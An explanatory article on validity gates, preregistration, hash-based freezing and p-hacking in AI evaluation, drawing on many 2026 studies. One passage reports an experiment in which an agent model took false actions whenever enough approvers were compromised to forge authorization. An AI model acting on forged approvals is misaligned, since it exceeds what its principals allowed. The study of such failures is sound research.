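# Validity gates for AI evaluation results: preregistration, scorer and pairing audits, and the exclusion of invalid matched units

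## What a validity gate is, and how matched comparisons work

In AI evaluation, a validity gate is a rule, fixed before anyone knows the results, for deciding whether a piece of data may enter the analysis. Such rules matter most when an evaluator compares two conditions on the same tasks. For example, an evaluator might want to know which of two prompts gets more right answers from a language model on 200 arithmetic word problems. With prompt A, the evaluator asks the model to write out its working before answering, and with prompt B, to give only the answer. The evaluator gives the model every problem once under each prompt and marks each answer right or wrong.

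During an evaluation, the provider's server may drop a call, the model may write "forty" where the scoring program accepts only "40", or a script may send one problem twice under prompt A and never under prompt B. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count the record as a failure, drop it or run the problem again. An evaluator who already knows which prompt is ahead can bias the result without meaning to. With a validity gate, the evaluator makes that decision while nobody can tell which prompt it will help.

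An *item* is one task in the test set, here one word problem. A *run* is one execution of the test with a given model and settings. The *scorer* is the program, person or model that turns an output into a score, and an outcome is *binary* if the only possible scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *matched unit* is one item observed under every condition, called a *pair* when there are two conditions. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the study is designed to estimate, including how failures and missing results count. An example is "the difference in the share of problems solved at the first attempt, with a dropped call counted as a failure". "Which prompt is better" is too vague to be an estimand.

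An analysis is *confirmatory* if the evaluator fixed it before seeing the data it uses, and *exploratory* if the evaluator chose or changed it afterwards. In real projects, some analyses fall in between. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of the intermediate values models hold while solving problems, labels each of its analyses by status. Some had thresholds frozen in a commit before the run. Others were added later, but with a rule for interpreting the result that was written down before the result was seen. The paper uses "exploratory" more strictly than usual, only for analyses whose decision rule was in the code before the data but which had no frozen preregistration (a dated record of hypotheses, design, exclusions and analysis).

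### What makes a rule a validity gate

Evaluators have to set a validity gate before they know the results, and its criteria have to depend on how the data were produced, regardless of which result the data support. Evaluators usually also freeze the gate with a hash or a dated commit, so that any later change is visible.

The term "validity gate" is not standard, and most of the documented practice comes from 2026 preprints, often by small teams. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build software agents, uses "validity gates" to check that the finished agent runs and produces its output before anyone grades it. A crash at this stage is often the fault of the model that built the agent, so it is a finding about that model. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses "gate" for a whole decision document, with exclusion rules and consequences, committed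 before the researchers read the results. They drafted the first such document while its run was under way. It still meets the definition because nobody had read a sample, but outsiders have to take more on trust than if it had been written before the run.

A validity gate is separate from the success threshold for the hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse because evaluators fix both in advance and both end in pass or fail. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) separates them with three registered verdicts. A run is INVALID if an integrity or execution rule fails. If the run is sound, it is SUPPORTED when all 27 support criteria pass and NOT_SUPPORTED when any of them fails. Validity comes first because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look like a real null result.

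Both stages of that trial ended NOT_SUPPORTED, but one of the second stage's 13 gates failed. The gate required a single execution attempt, and three computations had to run again after timing out during a check of stored attestation files. Read literally, the registered ladder makes the stage INVALID, and the software recorded it that way. Panossian sets the label aside, arguing that the timeout came before the program read any sample's input and that no check on the data failed. The argument is reasonable, but it is a judgement made after the event, which the ladder was meant to prevent. A more narrowly worded gate would have made it unnecessary. The choice of label doesn't affect any positive claim, because the stage also failed the support criteria.

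Data cleaning can apply the same rules as a validity gate, but later. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) compares systems that turn questions into database queries. It excludes the same six of 44 questions from both arms, five because the reference query was faulty or incompatible with the database engine and one because of a dispute about what the question asked for. These reasons are sensible, but the list was drawn up after the outputs had been inspected, as the paper openly states. Freezing the list before rescoring everything prevented further changes, but it could not undo any influence from having seen the outputs. The paper also reports results on all 44 questions, with every missing or unsuccessful one counted against the system, which is a different estimand and a useful check on the first.

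Validity gates check data integrity, not construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists the two as separate threats to its conclusions. A comparison based on word problems, for example, can pass every gate even if word problems are a poor test of mathematical reasoning.

Even a rule set before the results are seen can end up selecting for success instead of validity. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents respect limits on who may approve an action. To enter one of the experiments, a model first had to pass frozen behavioural controls in a pilot. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super produced well-formed output but failed the controls, so only Llama 4 Maverick entered. Llama took no false actions when too few signers were compromised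 to forge an approval, and took false actions every time when enough were. The researchers concede that their criterion mixed technical validity with expected behaviour and excluded well-formed but cautious responses. Llama's results are therefore weak evidence about models in general.

### Unit gates and study gates

A *unit gate* admits or rejects one matched unit. A *study gate* admits or rejects a whole run, model or study.

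Unit gates often apply to single attempts, because losing one attempt leaves its pair incomplete. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate a computer, has a preregistered table of events that separates faults of the apparatus from faults of the agent. If the provider rejects a request before the agent has acted, the attempt does not count and is replaced from a declared reserve. If the agent uses up its 48 actions without success, the attempt stays and counts as a failure. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a different criterion for multiple-choice questions. An instance enters the consistency scores only if the model showed baseline competence on the original question. This rule is legitimate, but it narrows the estimand to such questions.

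Study gates apply to totals or to the identity of the system being tested. The plan for *VERITYGATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether model-written text is faithful to structured evidence, requires aborting a run if more than 5% of calls to the provider fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) registered 21 routes, meaning particular models at particular endpoints. Six routes failed prespecified checks, such as response reliability, and were not silently replaced.

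*Before the Choice* (2026) has both kinds of gate and a success threshold. It tests whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, can detect representations of a future choice. The study excluded 9 of its 4,800 generated test cases for exact ties and 1,000 for choices that were not optimal, and a further 359 could not be evaluated. Of the 3,432 left, 293 pairs from 200 families belonged to the primary comparison. The study gate required at least 180 pairs and more than 100 families, so the study passed. The hypothesis then failed because the probe was right on 2.0% of pairs, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice.

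### The two-by-two table

Suppose 180 of the 200 word problems yield exactly one valid answer under each prompt. Each of these pairs of answers falls into one of four cells.

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **Total** | 105 | 75 | 180 |

Of 180 problems, prompt A solves 120 and prompt B solves 105. The 90 that both solve cancel, leaving 30 that only A solves and 15 that only B solves. The difference is therefore (30 − 15)/180, or 8.3 percentage points.

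The usual way to ask whether that is more than luck is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Write b for the pairs that only A gets right and c for those that only B gets right. These are the *discordant pairs*, 45 in all. If the two prompts are equally good, a discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Each toss moves b − c up or down by 1 and contributes a variance of 1, so the variance of b − c is b + c. Squaring the gap and dividing by its variance gives the statistic:

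(b − c)² / (b + c) = 15² / 45 = 5.0

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The uncorrected test gives a p-value of about 0.025, and an exact calculation from the coin tosses gives about 0.036.

The formula doesn't use the 135 pairs on which the prompts agree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which uses the test to detect damage from making a model cheaper to run, shows why leaving them out doesn't weaken the signal. The strength of the signal is the difference in accuracy times the square root of N/p, where N is the number of pairs and p is the discordant share. In this example it is 0.083 × √(180/0.25), or 2.24, whose square is the 5.0 above. Dropping the agreeing pairs raises the difference to 15/45, lowers N to 45 and raises p to 1, which gives 2.24 again. The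 agreeing pairs do affect the size of the effect, since without them the difference would be 33.3 points instead of 8.3.

Ignoring the matching weakens the test. Treating the two prompts as separate samples of 180 problems each gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the same 8.3-point difference. Readers also can't calculate the matched test statistic from the two accuracies alone, because different cell counts can produce the same accuracies. For example, cells of 70, 50, 35 and 25 also give 120 and 105 correct answers, but the statistic falls to about 2.6.

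Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, applied the test to models that keep their facts in an external database. They deleted a fact, then asked for it with retrieval on and with retrieval off. In the database variant with the most decoys, 418 pairs were correct only with retrieval on. At most 4 pairs in any of their four custom variants were correct only with retrieval off. On the original database, only 4 of 600 pairs were discordant, all in the same direction, and the exact p-value was 0.125. With fewer than six discordant pairs, the exact two-sided test cannot reach 0.05, however many pairs agree.

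The coin-toss argument assumes that pairs are independent. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) warns that clustering inflates the significance of its pooled test, in which one program supplied 64 of the 105 discordant pairs. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical AI, notes that the test also misses a change that helps some cases and hurts as many others, because the effects cancel. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found that two compressed versions of one model were only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. A small difference, or a failure to detect one, does not prove that two conditions are equivalent.

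The table works only if each pair has exactly one score, either 0 or 1, under each condition. A problem with an answer under A but none under B has no cell. A problem with two answers under A, one right and one wrong, falls into two cells, and a score of 0.5 fits in none. An evaluator can adopt a rule for placing such cases in the table, but the choice of rule changes the estimand, and no rule has yet been chosen for the 20 problems left out of the table.

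### The order in which gates act

Each gate relies on the ones before it, so the order matters. Before the run, the evaluator checks the materials. At this stage, Zhu and colleagues verified that the paired versions of a task gave the model identical prompts and that the hidden truth did not leak. The evaluator checks the scorer next, because every later count depends on its output. If the checker breaks down, *EnvOS* voids the attempt and replaces it only after the checker has been repaired and re-certified.

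The evaluator then joins the records into pairs by a key, the identifier that shows which observations belong together. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) documents an original analysis that matched records by list position instead. That analysis deleted missing values separately under each of ten conditions and cut every list to the shortest length, 383. After the first deletion, the same position could hold different cases in different lists. Joining by key left 369 complete blocks out of a possible 420.

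The evaluator can apply the unit gates only when the scores and pairs are sound. The study gate comes last because it depends on what passes the other gates. Skipping an early check can invalidate a whole experiment at this stage. In another of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues at first validated only the output of the final agent in a chain. A later audit found malformed messages from the intermediate agents, and the researchers excluded the whole experiment from the confirmatory analysis.

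## Freezing tasks, prompts and analysis plans before the run

Gates protect a result only if nobody can adjust them after seeing the scores, so evaluators freeze them along with the rest of the plan. An evaluator who freezes only the hypothesis, such as "prompt A will solve more of the 200 problems", can still decide afterwards which problems count, whether "forty" is a right answer and which statistical test to run. With these choices open, it's easy to find a combination that favours prompt A even if the prompts are equally good.

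### What to freeze

| To fix in advance | What an evaluator can do later if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Tasks and splits | Drop problems that hurt the favoured prompt, or move them out of the test set |
| Treatment assignment | Decide after the run which condition a doubtful record belongs to |
| Prompts | Reword the favoured prompt after reading its errors |
| Model identifier and decoding settings | Try several versions or temperatures and report one |
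| Parser and scorer | Accept "forty" once it is clear which prompt that helps |
| Exclusions | Reclassify an unwelcome failure as a technical fault |
| Estimand | Switch between all problems and only the answered ones |
| Statistical test | Run several and keep the one with the lowest p-value |
| Margins | Set "close enough" just wider than the observed difference |
| Correction for multiple tests | Leave failed comparisons out of the count |
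| Stopping rule | Stop while the favoured prompt is ahead |
| Retry rule | Rerun failures under one prompt only |

A dataset should be audited before it is frozen, because freezing it also locks in its faults. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a model to flag unsafe prompts: full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. They audited their data before training and found 990 rows with redacted prompts. They also found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows shared a prompt with the training set, and 34 of those had a different label there. Dropping the redacted and shared prompts left 1,709 test rows.

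The rule for selecting test items must also be fixed before the run. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how far language models change a probability estimate after reading one new sentence. Jhang shuffled the candidate items with a recorded random seed and took them in order, one per image. If an item concerned someone's race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, the next eligible item in the sequence replaced it. This left little room for picking favourable items, although a language model still had to judge which flagged items to exclude.

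A model's name often doesn't identify exactly what was run. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four preregistered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits, retry rules and parsers around a model. One model's configuration file declared a single layer for input and output, but its weights file held a separate output layer. Some serving programs follow the configuration and others load the stored layer, so the same download can run as two different models. In the five settings where the model gave readable answers, the two versions gave the same answer on only 66% to 74% of rows, although their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. The serving software and its version therefore belong in the freeze along with the weights.

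Evaluators cannot control some settings. Jhang ran gpt-6.1-sol through a command-line agent program and could not control the system prompt or sampling settings, so Jhang limited the conclusions to the model inside that program. Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name.

A setting frozen in advance can still be a poor one. At the learning rates that Alderete and colleagues had specified in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they chose both learning rates by the same search, the two methods were equivalent on the encoder, within a margin set before the runs. They ran the search only on that architecture. The original gap on the encoder was therefore largely due to the choice of learning rates. For methods that need tuning, it is better to freeze the search procedure and its budget than a single value.

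The choice of test can matter as much as the data. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied whether preference training, a late stage of building a chatbot, favours matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. Their preregistered statistical model gave a positive effect in nine of ten model lineages, but the confidence interval was above zero in only two. A paired test they adopted after preregistration gave an interval above zero in all ten. The paired test may be better because it compares replies to the same request. The paper discloses both results, but a reader who saw only the paired test would think the evidence much stronger than the registered analysis suggests.

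Researchers can avoid mistaking a detectable effect for an important one by setting a minimum effect size in advance. Jhang set the smallest shift of interest at 5 points and froze the wording of each possible verdict. One hypothesis was that models shift less when a fact is presented as "Someone said that" than when it is presented as something the reader learned. In the locally run Qwen3-8B, the difference was statistically detectable but only 1.97 points, so the verdict under the frozen wording was that the direction is confirmed and the estimate is below the smallest effect of interest.

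The number of tests in a correction also has to be fixed before the run. Xu and Chen used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. At an overall rate of 5%, eight comparisons each need a 99.375% interval (1 − 0.05/8), while four each need only a 98.75% interval. In their third study, Xu and Chen set the size of one family of comparisons at eight before they knew how many would qualify as confirmatory. Only four did, but Xu and Chen kept the wider intervals.

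Retries need a limit, and the trigger must not depend on whether the answer was right. When the parser could not read an answer, Jhang allowed one more attempt, used the first readable answer, and recorded the result as missing if neither attempt produced one. Even a retry after a technical failure can change a result. When one of Xu and Chen's automatic prompt searches ran out of memory, the restarted search drew a new random sample and could end with a different prompt.

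### Hashes, manifests and sealed rows

Evaluators usually freeze a file with SHA-256, a public function that turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash before the run and the file later, and anyone can check that the two match.

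For the comparison of two prompts, a freeze could work like this:

1. The evaluator writes the plan and gathers every file it depends on: the problems, the prompts, the model settings, the parser, the scorer and the analysis program.
2. A script computes the hash of each file and lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*.
3. The evaluator commits the manifest to a version-control system such as git.
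4. Before each stage of the run, the program recomputes the hashes and stops if a file is missing or different.
5. The evaluator settles any remaining choices on development problems, and freezes those choices too, before sending the model the first test problem.
6. The frozen analysis program runs on the test outputs.

Step 4 is easy to skip because a manifest feels like protection even if no program ever reads it. In Xu and Chen's second study, the program stopped just before the test stage because a pinned file was missing from the rented machine. The file listed rows to exclude from the analysis because someone could have recovered their answers. The researchers copied the file across, compared its hash with the pinned one and ran the step again. Nobody had read any results by then, so the stop did almost no harm.

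*Sealed* test rows are rows that no model call uses until every choice is locked. Xu and Chen split their tasks into search, replication and test rows in a 40:20:40 ratio. A program called GEPA used only the search rows to look for better prompts. The researchers stored the selected prompts in a record and committed its hash before the first test call. In the second study they did not open the record, and later checks compared only hashes.

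In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) used a similar split to find which layers of a network write wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics. They chose the layers and the pass criteria on 1,000 discovery cases, froze them in git, and then scored 2,253 new cases. A Phi-4 layer that was not on the frozen list also stood out in the pooled data. If the list had not been frozen, they could have added this layer and presented it as a prediction. They left it off and reported that 23 of 29 preregistered checks had passed.

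A hash hides a file's contents only if nobody can guess them. Xu and Chen hashed the full text of each request, and in one experiment the requests contained the correct answers. One of them uploaded the lists of hashes to a chatbot by mistake. Anyone who knew the rest of a request could insert each possible answer, hash the result and look for a match, which takes at most two tries for a yes-or-no question. The researchers dropped the seven affected rows, whether or not anyone had tried this. Adding a long, secret random string to each text before hashing prevents the attack.

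A *fingerprint* is a single hash that covers everything that could affect a result. Jhang's fingerprint covered the plan, the sampling, the prompts, the parser, the program that made the calls and the test materials. After the formal run had started, Jhang changed how the program handled calls to gpt-6.1-sol that never reached the server. The change was unrelated to scoring, but it altered the fingerprint, so Jhang reran both the development set and the formal set for that model and excluded the earlier results from the analysis. Rerunning the development set makes sense because that set is meant to show that the setup works, and a pass under the old program is weak evidence about the new one.

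Xu and Chen allowed a change without a new registration if it did not alter the request text, parsing, scoring or order of calls, and if a dry run reproduced the recorded hashes. This rule saves computing time, but someone has to judge whether a change qualifies. Using a fingerprint avoids that judgement, but an evaluator who dislikes the early results can make a trivial edit to get a new set, so evaluators should keep discarded results on file with the reason for discarding them.

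Hashing a plan and its code does not ensure that they agree. In Xu and Chen's third study, the preregistration defined a warning flag for prompt searches that had accepted no new prompt, but the frozen code raised the flag whenever a search ended with its starting prompt. None of the 16 searches met the written definition, but the code flagged four. No verdict depended on the flag.

A similar gap in Xu and Chen's first study did affect a label. The written rule for one hypothesis had a general clause and two listed cases that covered less than the clause, so one result was either a failure or inconclusive, depending on the reading. After seeing the outputs, they followed the general clause, which the code implemented, and reported the counts under both readings. Running the code on invented data before freezing it would catch many such gaps. The plan should also state whether the text or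 the code governs if they differ.

### What each record proves

A private hash shows that two files are identical, but not when either was written. Xu and Chen recorded the freeze times of their first three studies only in a private repository. They published the preregistrations with the paper, so a reader can confirm that the first one matches its hash, but not that it existed on 30 September 2026, as Xu and Chen acknowledge. Jhang also hashed the plan before the formal runs, and the same limit applies to any hash that no outsider received at the time.

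Git commits also record their order. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an early commit without changing all the later hashes. But the dates come from the author's own computer, and someone who has kept a repository private can rebuild its whole history. Pushing the commit to a public host is much stronger evidence, because other people can copy it and the host can record when it arrived. Agarwal and colleagues' freeze in git is therefore only as convincing as the evidence of when they pushed it.

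With a public registry, an independent organisation holds both the plan and its date. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study on the Open Science Framework at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and made the freeze commit four minutes later. The entry was embargoed until the paper was published. It proves that the plan existed by the time of registration, but readers still depend on the researchers' logs to show that nobody had already run the study. A registry entry also cannot make researchers follow the plan, and this was the only one of the four studies in which Xu and Chen had to withdraw every confirmatory claim.

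None of these records shows that the plan was any good. Outsiders have to judge that by reviewing the protocol before the data exist, while the plan can still be changed. Jhang had language models review the plan before the freeze, and so did Xu and Chen. Such a review can catch mistakes, but the researchers choose the reviewer and decide what to do with its comments. In Xu and Chen's first study, the model Codex reviewed the plan without access to the repository, and they decided to drop the seven leaked rows after its last review.

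Alderete and colleagues gave reviewers their frozen plans and run records with the finished paper, and planned to release them publicly later. Reviewers can use these materials to check the paper against the plan, but they cannot improve a design that has already run. An archive submitted with the results also does not independently show when the plan was written.

### Amendments and deviations

An amendment is a change to the plan made before the data it affects exist, or at least before anyone has seen them. A deviation is a departure from the plan that happens, or comes to light, after that point. An analysis can stay confirmatory after an amendment, but after a deviation it normally becomes exploratory unless the plan already had a rule for that case.

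The date of a change doesn't always show how much the researchers knew when they made it, which is what matters. Xu and Chen's log therefore gives the date and reason for each change, the rule they applied and the outputs they had seen by then. Corrections to a frozen file also belong in a log like this, because editing the file would change its hash.

It is often best to keep an inconvenient rule unchanged. In their third study, Xu and Chen required each new benchmark to have at least 1,000 test rows, and one candidate had 977. They could legitimately have lowered the threshold before any model call, but they kept it and ran the benchmark as exploratory, with no verdicts.

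Changes during a run are harder to classify. During the third study's prompt searches, Xu and Chen changed a safety check so that it recorded a problem instead of stopping the search. They had made no replication or test calls by then, and the scoring stayed the same, so the change was an amendment with respect to the test data. But the frozen code would have stopped those searches, and nobody knows which prompts it would have selected, so the results apply to the amended procedure.

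Kou and colleagues predicted that chatbots would match users' dialects more as the researchers added more training examples that rewarded matching. With 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 added examples, matching on dialect features outside those examples did not rise. After the preregistration, the researchers added a test with 60,000 examples, where matching rose in all four training runs, by between 0.023 and 0.090 on a scale where 1 means full matching. They report that the predicted gradual rise did not occur and label the 60,000-example test as a later addition. The effect at 60,000 examples may well be real, since it appeared in every run, but its size varied almost fourfold. A new study with the number of examples fixed in advance would be a fairer test.

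In their fourth study, Xu and Chen had promised to compute the hashes of all request texts and log them before the first replication call. Their program instead computed each list of hashes just before the calls it covered, and saved it on the rented machine. They disclosed this before the replication stage began, as a change that affected no result. After they had read all the results, Codex pointed out that under their own rules any departure from a registered procedure was a deviation, and any deviation made every claim in the study descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the five of the twelve claims that had met their criteria lost that status.

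Nothing suggests that the missing commit changed a result. Xu and Chen nevertheless chose a strict reading of their rule after seeing the outcome, as Panossian chose a lenient one. The strict reading is easier to trust because it went against the researchers' interests, but it excluded sound comparisons because a record was missing. A better rule would specify in advance which claims each kind of departure can affect, and downgrade only those.

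## What preregistration protects against, and how well

Xu and Chen lost five confirmatory claims because of a missing record, although none of their numbers changed. An evaluator who takes that risk by registering a plan needs a good reason. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Researchers can analyse most studies in many defensible ways.
2. If they choose among those analyses by looking at the results, they are more likely to report a false positive, meaning an effect that does not exist.
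3. If they commit to one analysis before seeing the results, they can no longer choose.

If all three are true, a positive result is stronger evidence when the evaluator chose the analysis in advance.

### How choosing an analysis produces false positives

Vaccaro (2026) shows in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* how widely results can vary with an experiment's design. The experiment tests language models for anchoring, the human tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. Vaccaro created 2,430 versions by combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below 0 to above 1.

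A researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring by picking versions. This range somewhat overstates an honest analyst's freedom, because changing the question or the model partly changes the experiment, and the extremes of 2,430 results will include some noise. Vaccaro presents the range as an illustration and makes no claim about how often researchers pick this way.

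Suppose an evaluator tries 11 configurations, each a complete set of choices about prompt, settings and output format. There is no real effect, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that none of the 11 tests gives a false positive is 0.95¹¹, or 57%, so the chance of at least one is 43%. An evaluator who reports only the configuration that "worked" will claim a 5% error rate when the error rate of the whole search was 43%. Trying analyses until one is significant, and reporting only that one, is called *p-hacking*.

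Real configurations usually share a model, the test items and much of the prompt, so they tend to make errors together. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models whether texts written by people were written by AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "AI" for 13%, 13% and 11% of texts under the three configurations that gave it ten texts at a time, and for none under the other eight. If 11 configurations always agreed, the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%. If they were equivalent to about four independent tests, it would be 19%. The 43% chance for 11 independent tests is therefore probably too high for 11 related configurations, but researchers can try more than 11, and with 30 independent tests the chance is 79%.

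Repeated tests can raise the chance of a false positive even when they share most of their data. For example, an evaluator could test after every batch of problems and stop as soon as the difference is significant. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which argues for preregistration in language processing, explains that registration forms ask for the sample size to prevent this.

An evaluator can also get a false positive this way after running only one test. Suppose the evaluator reads the outputs of the word-problem comparison, notices that prompt A often produces "forty", and decides that words should count. That decision is reasonable, but the evaluator might have made a different one if the outputs had been different. Statisticians call this the *garden of forking paths*. Committing to a scoring rule before seeing the outputs can solve this problem, but a correction for multiple tests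 can't, because nobody knows how many tests the evaluator would have been willing to run.

Preregistration protects against selection, but it doesn't correct a biased measurement. For example, a prompt that hints at the desired answer can produce a false positive on the first attempt, even if the prompt was registered in advance.

### Templates for AI studies

Vaccaro's position paper argues that experiments with AI agents as participants, for example in economic games, need preregistration more than most research because they combine many free choices with runs that take seconds and cost pennies. Experiments on people also offer many free choices, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions a researcher can try. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test sets and metrics are usually fixed.

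Most fields in Vaccaro's template cover things any evaluator should fix in advance, such as exact model versions, full prompts and rules for refused answers. In a more unusual field, the researcher reports how many prompts they tried in the pilot, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. In another, they list every variation they plan to use as a robustness check and promise to report them all. A study that registers three models and reports all three is much stronger than one that tries six and reports the three that worked. The template also allows staged designs, in which a researcher registers a rule such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, add 500 tokens of context" before there are any pilot results.

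A single registered configuration may be arbitrary, and registering a prompt's wording doesn't make a finding that depends on that wording more general. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining them. In the word-problem comparison, the evaluator could register five wordings of each prompt and commit to reporting the average difference. This takes five times as many calls, but the result is better evidence about the effect of showing one's working in general.

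An earlier proposal covers predictive modelling, in which researchers build models to forecast an outcome. They normally fit several candidates on training data, choose among them on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) explain that even a clean test set is not enough, because a researcher can still choose the problem. Using one dataset of social media posts, a model can predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts with close to 100% accuracy, mainly because few posts do. When it predicts the number of re-posts instead, it explains only about 35% of the variation. Both figures can come from an untouched test set, and a researcher who has seen both will be tempted to publish the first.

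Ordinary preregistration would also fix the type of model in advance. Jessica Hullman, a member of the project, calls this needlessly restrictive in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, because researchers in this field will accept any model that predicts well. The protocol therefore has two stages. Before any training, the researcher registers the question, the outcome, the features, the data splits, the metrics and the baselines. After training and validation, but before opening the test data, the researcher registers the chosen model and how it was trained. Before the first stage, the researcher may check the data for missing or wrongly coded values but may not look at correlations between features and the outcome.

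The team watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the protocol to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to be specific about metrics and data transformations. Afterwards the team asked what else the students might have tried if the test score had been disappointing. Three described steps, such as retuning the model and testing it again on the same data, that would make the score too optimistic unless the steps were fully reported.

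The interviews show that even people who have just heard the reasons for preregistration feel the temptation. They are weak evidence that the protocol works, because six people answered a hypothetical question and there was no comparison group. Hullman also warns against treating registration as a stamp of good science and describes it as an honour system.

### Secret trials and the next unreleased model

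None of these templates stops a researcher from trying 50 prompts in private and registering the one that worked. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues (2023), who saw little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make registration more necessary, and gives the example of systematic reviews, for which registries are now widely endorsed even though anyone can reanalyse published studies at almost no cost.

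That reply shows why a commitment would be valuable, but not how anyone could verify it. Disclosing the pilot history helps readers if the researcher is honest, and makes lying somewhat riskier if not. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final configuration, but doesn't show them the 49 that failed.

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make secret trials impossible. Registration works well for a new experiment on people because the data do not exist yet. An existing language model can produce its "data" at any time, so their protocol uses a model that nobody can run yet:

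1. The researcher develops the prompts and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers all of it, with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

Testing the protocol required tasks where any positive finding had to be false. In one task, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as human- or AI-written. Humans presumably wrote all of them, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day was lower in calories. No diet or other intervention took place between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time.

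The researchers tried 11 configurations on each task. Some used a plain prompt, some hinted at the desired answer or gave examples, and others changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. They counted a configuration as "hacked" on a given model if at least 3% of its valid answers were "AI", or if at least 53% named the second day as lower. They then checked whether the same configuration met the threshold on the next model released, skipping models without valid output. The set had 14 models from before the registration and six from after it, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

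| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% AI-written | 50% lower on the second day |
| Bar for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacked results, out of all valid results with a later model to compare | 23 of 186 | 44 of 173 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| All results below the bar, hacked or not | 87.6% | 74.6% |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the protocol would have blocked nearly three-quarters of the hacks. That figure is less impressive when compared with the bottom row of the table, which is simple arithmetic on their published results. In the food task, a hack failed on the next model about as often as any result fell below the bar, so a configuration that crossed the bar on one model was no more likely than any other to cross it on the next. Many of these hacks may be noise. Labelling the 100 pairs by coin toss would reach the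 53% bar about 31% of the time. The researchers note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. They chose the lower bar to make small shifts detectable.

The peer-review task is more informative. About 26% of its hacks carried over, compared with 12% of all results meeting the threshold, so some configurations misled more than one model. Four of the six that carried over presented ten reviews at once. Results from these configurations were correlated, so the published 95% interval for the share that did not carry over (73.9%, interval 53.5% to 87.5%) is probably too narrow.

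The protocol is still useful if most of the hacks are luck, because a lucky result should disappear when someone repeats the measurement. But then it's unclear how much of the protection comes from the new model, since running the registered configuration on the old model with new items might work nearly as well. The researchers made this kind of comparison only for real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, and found that the next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, which is consistent with equal sensitivity but does not prove it.

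They also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had met the threshold on the preceding model, GPT 5.4, fell below it on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. Using it doesn't seem to have exaggerated the result, since starting from the model before it, GPT 5.3 Chat, gives five failures out of five. Both counts are too small for a reliable estimate of the true failure rate.

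A researcher might try to get around the protocol by registering the configuration that produced the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Thomas and colleagues simulated both strategies, and at least 60% of the hacks failed. When they limited the eligible models to a single company, at least 50% failed, although some of these counts were very small.

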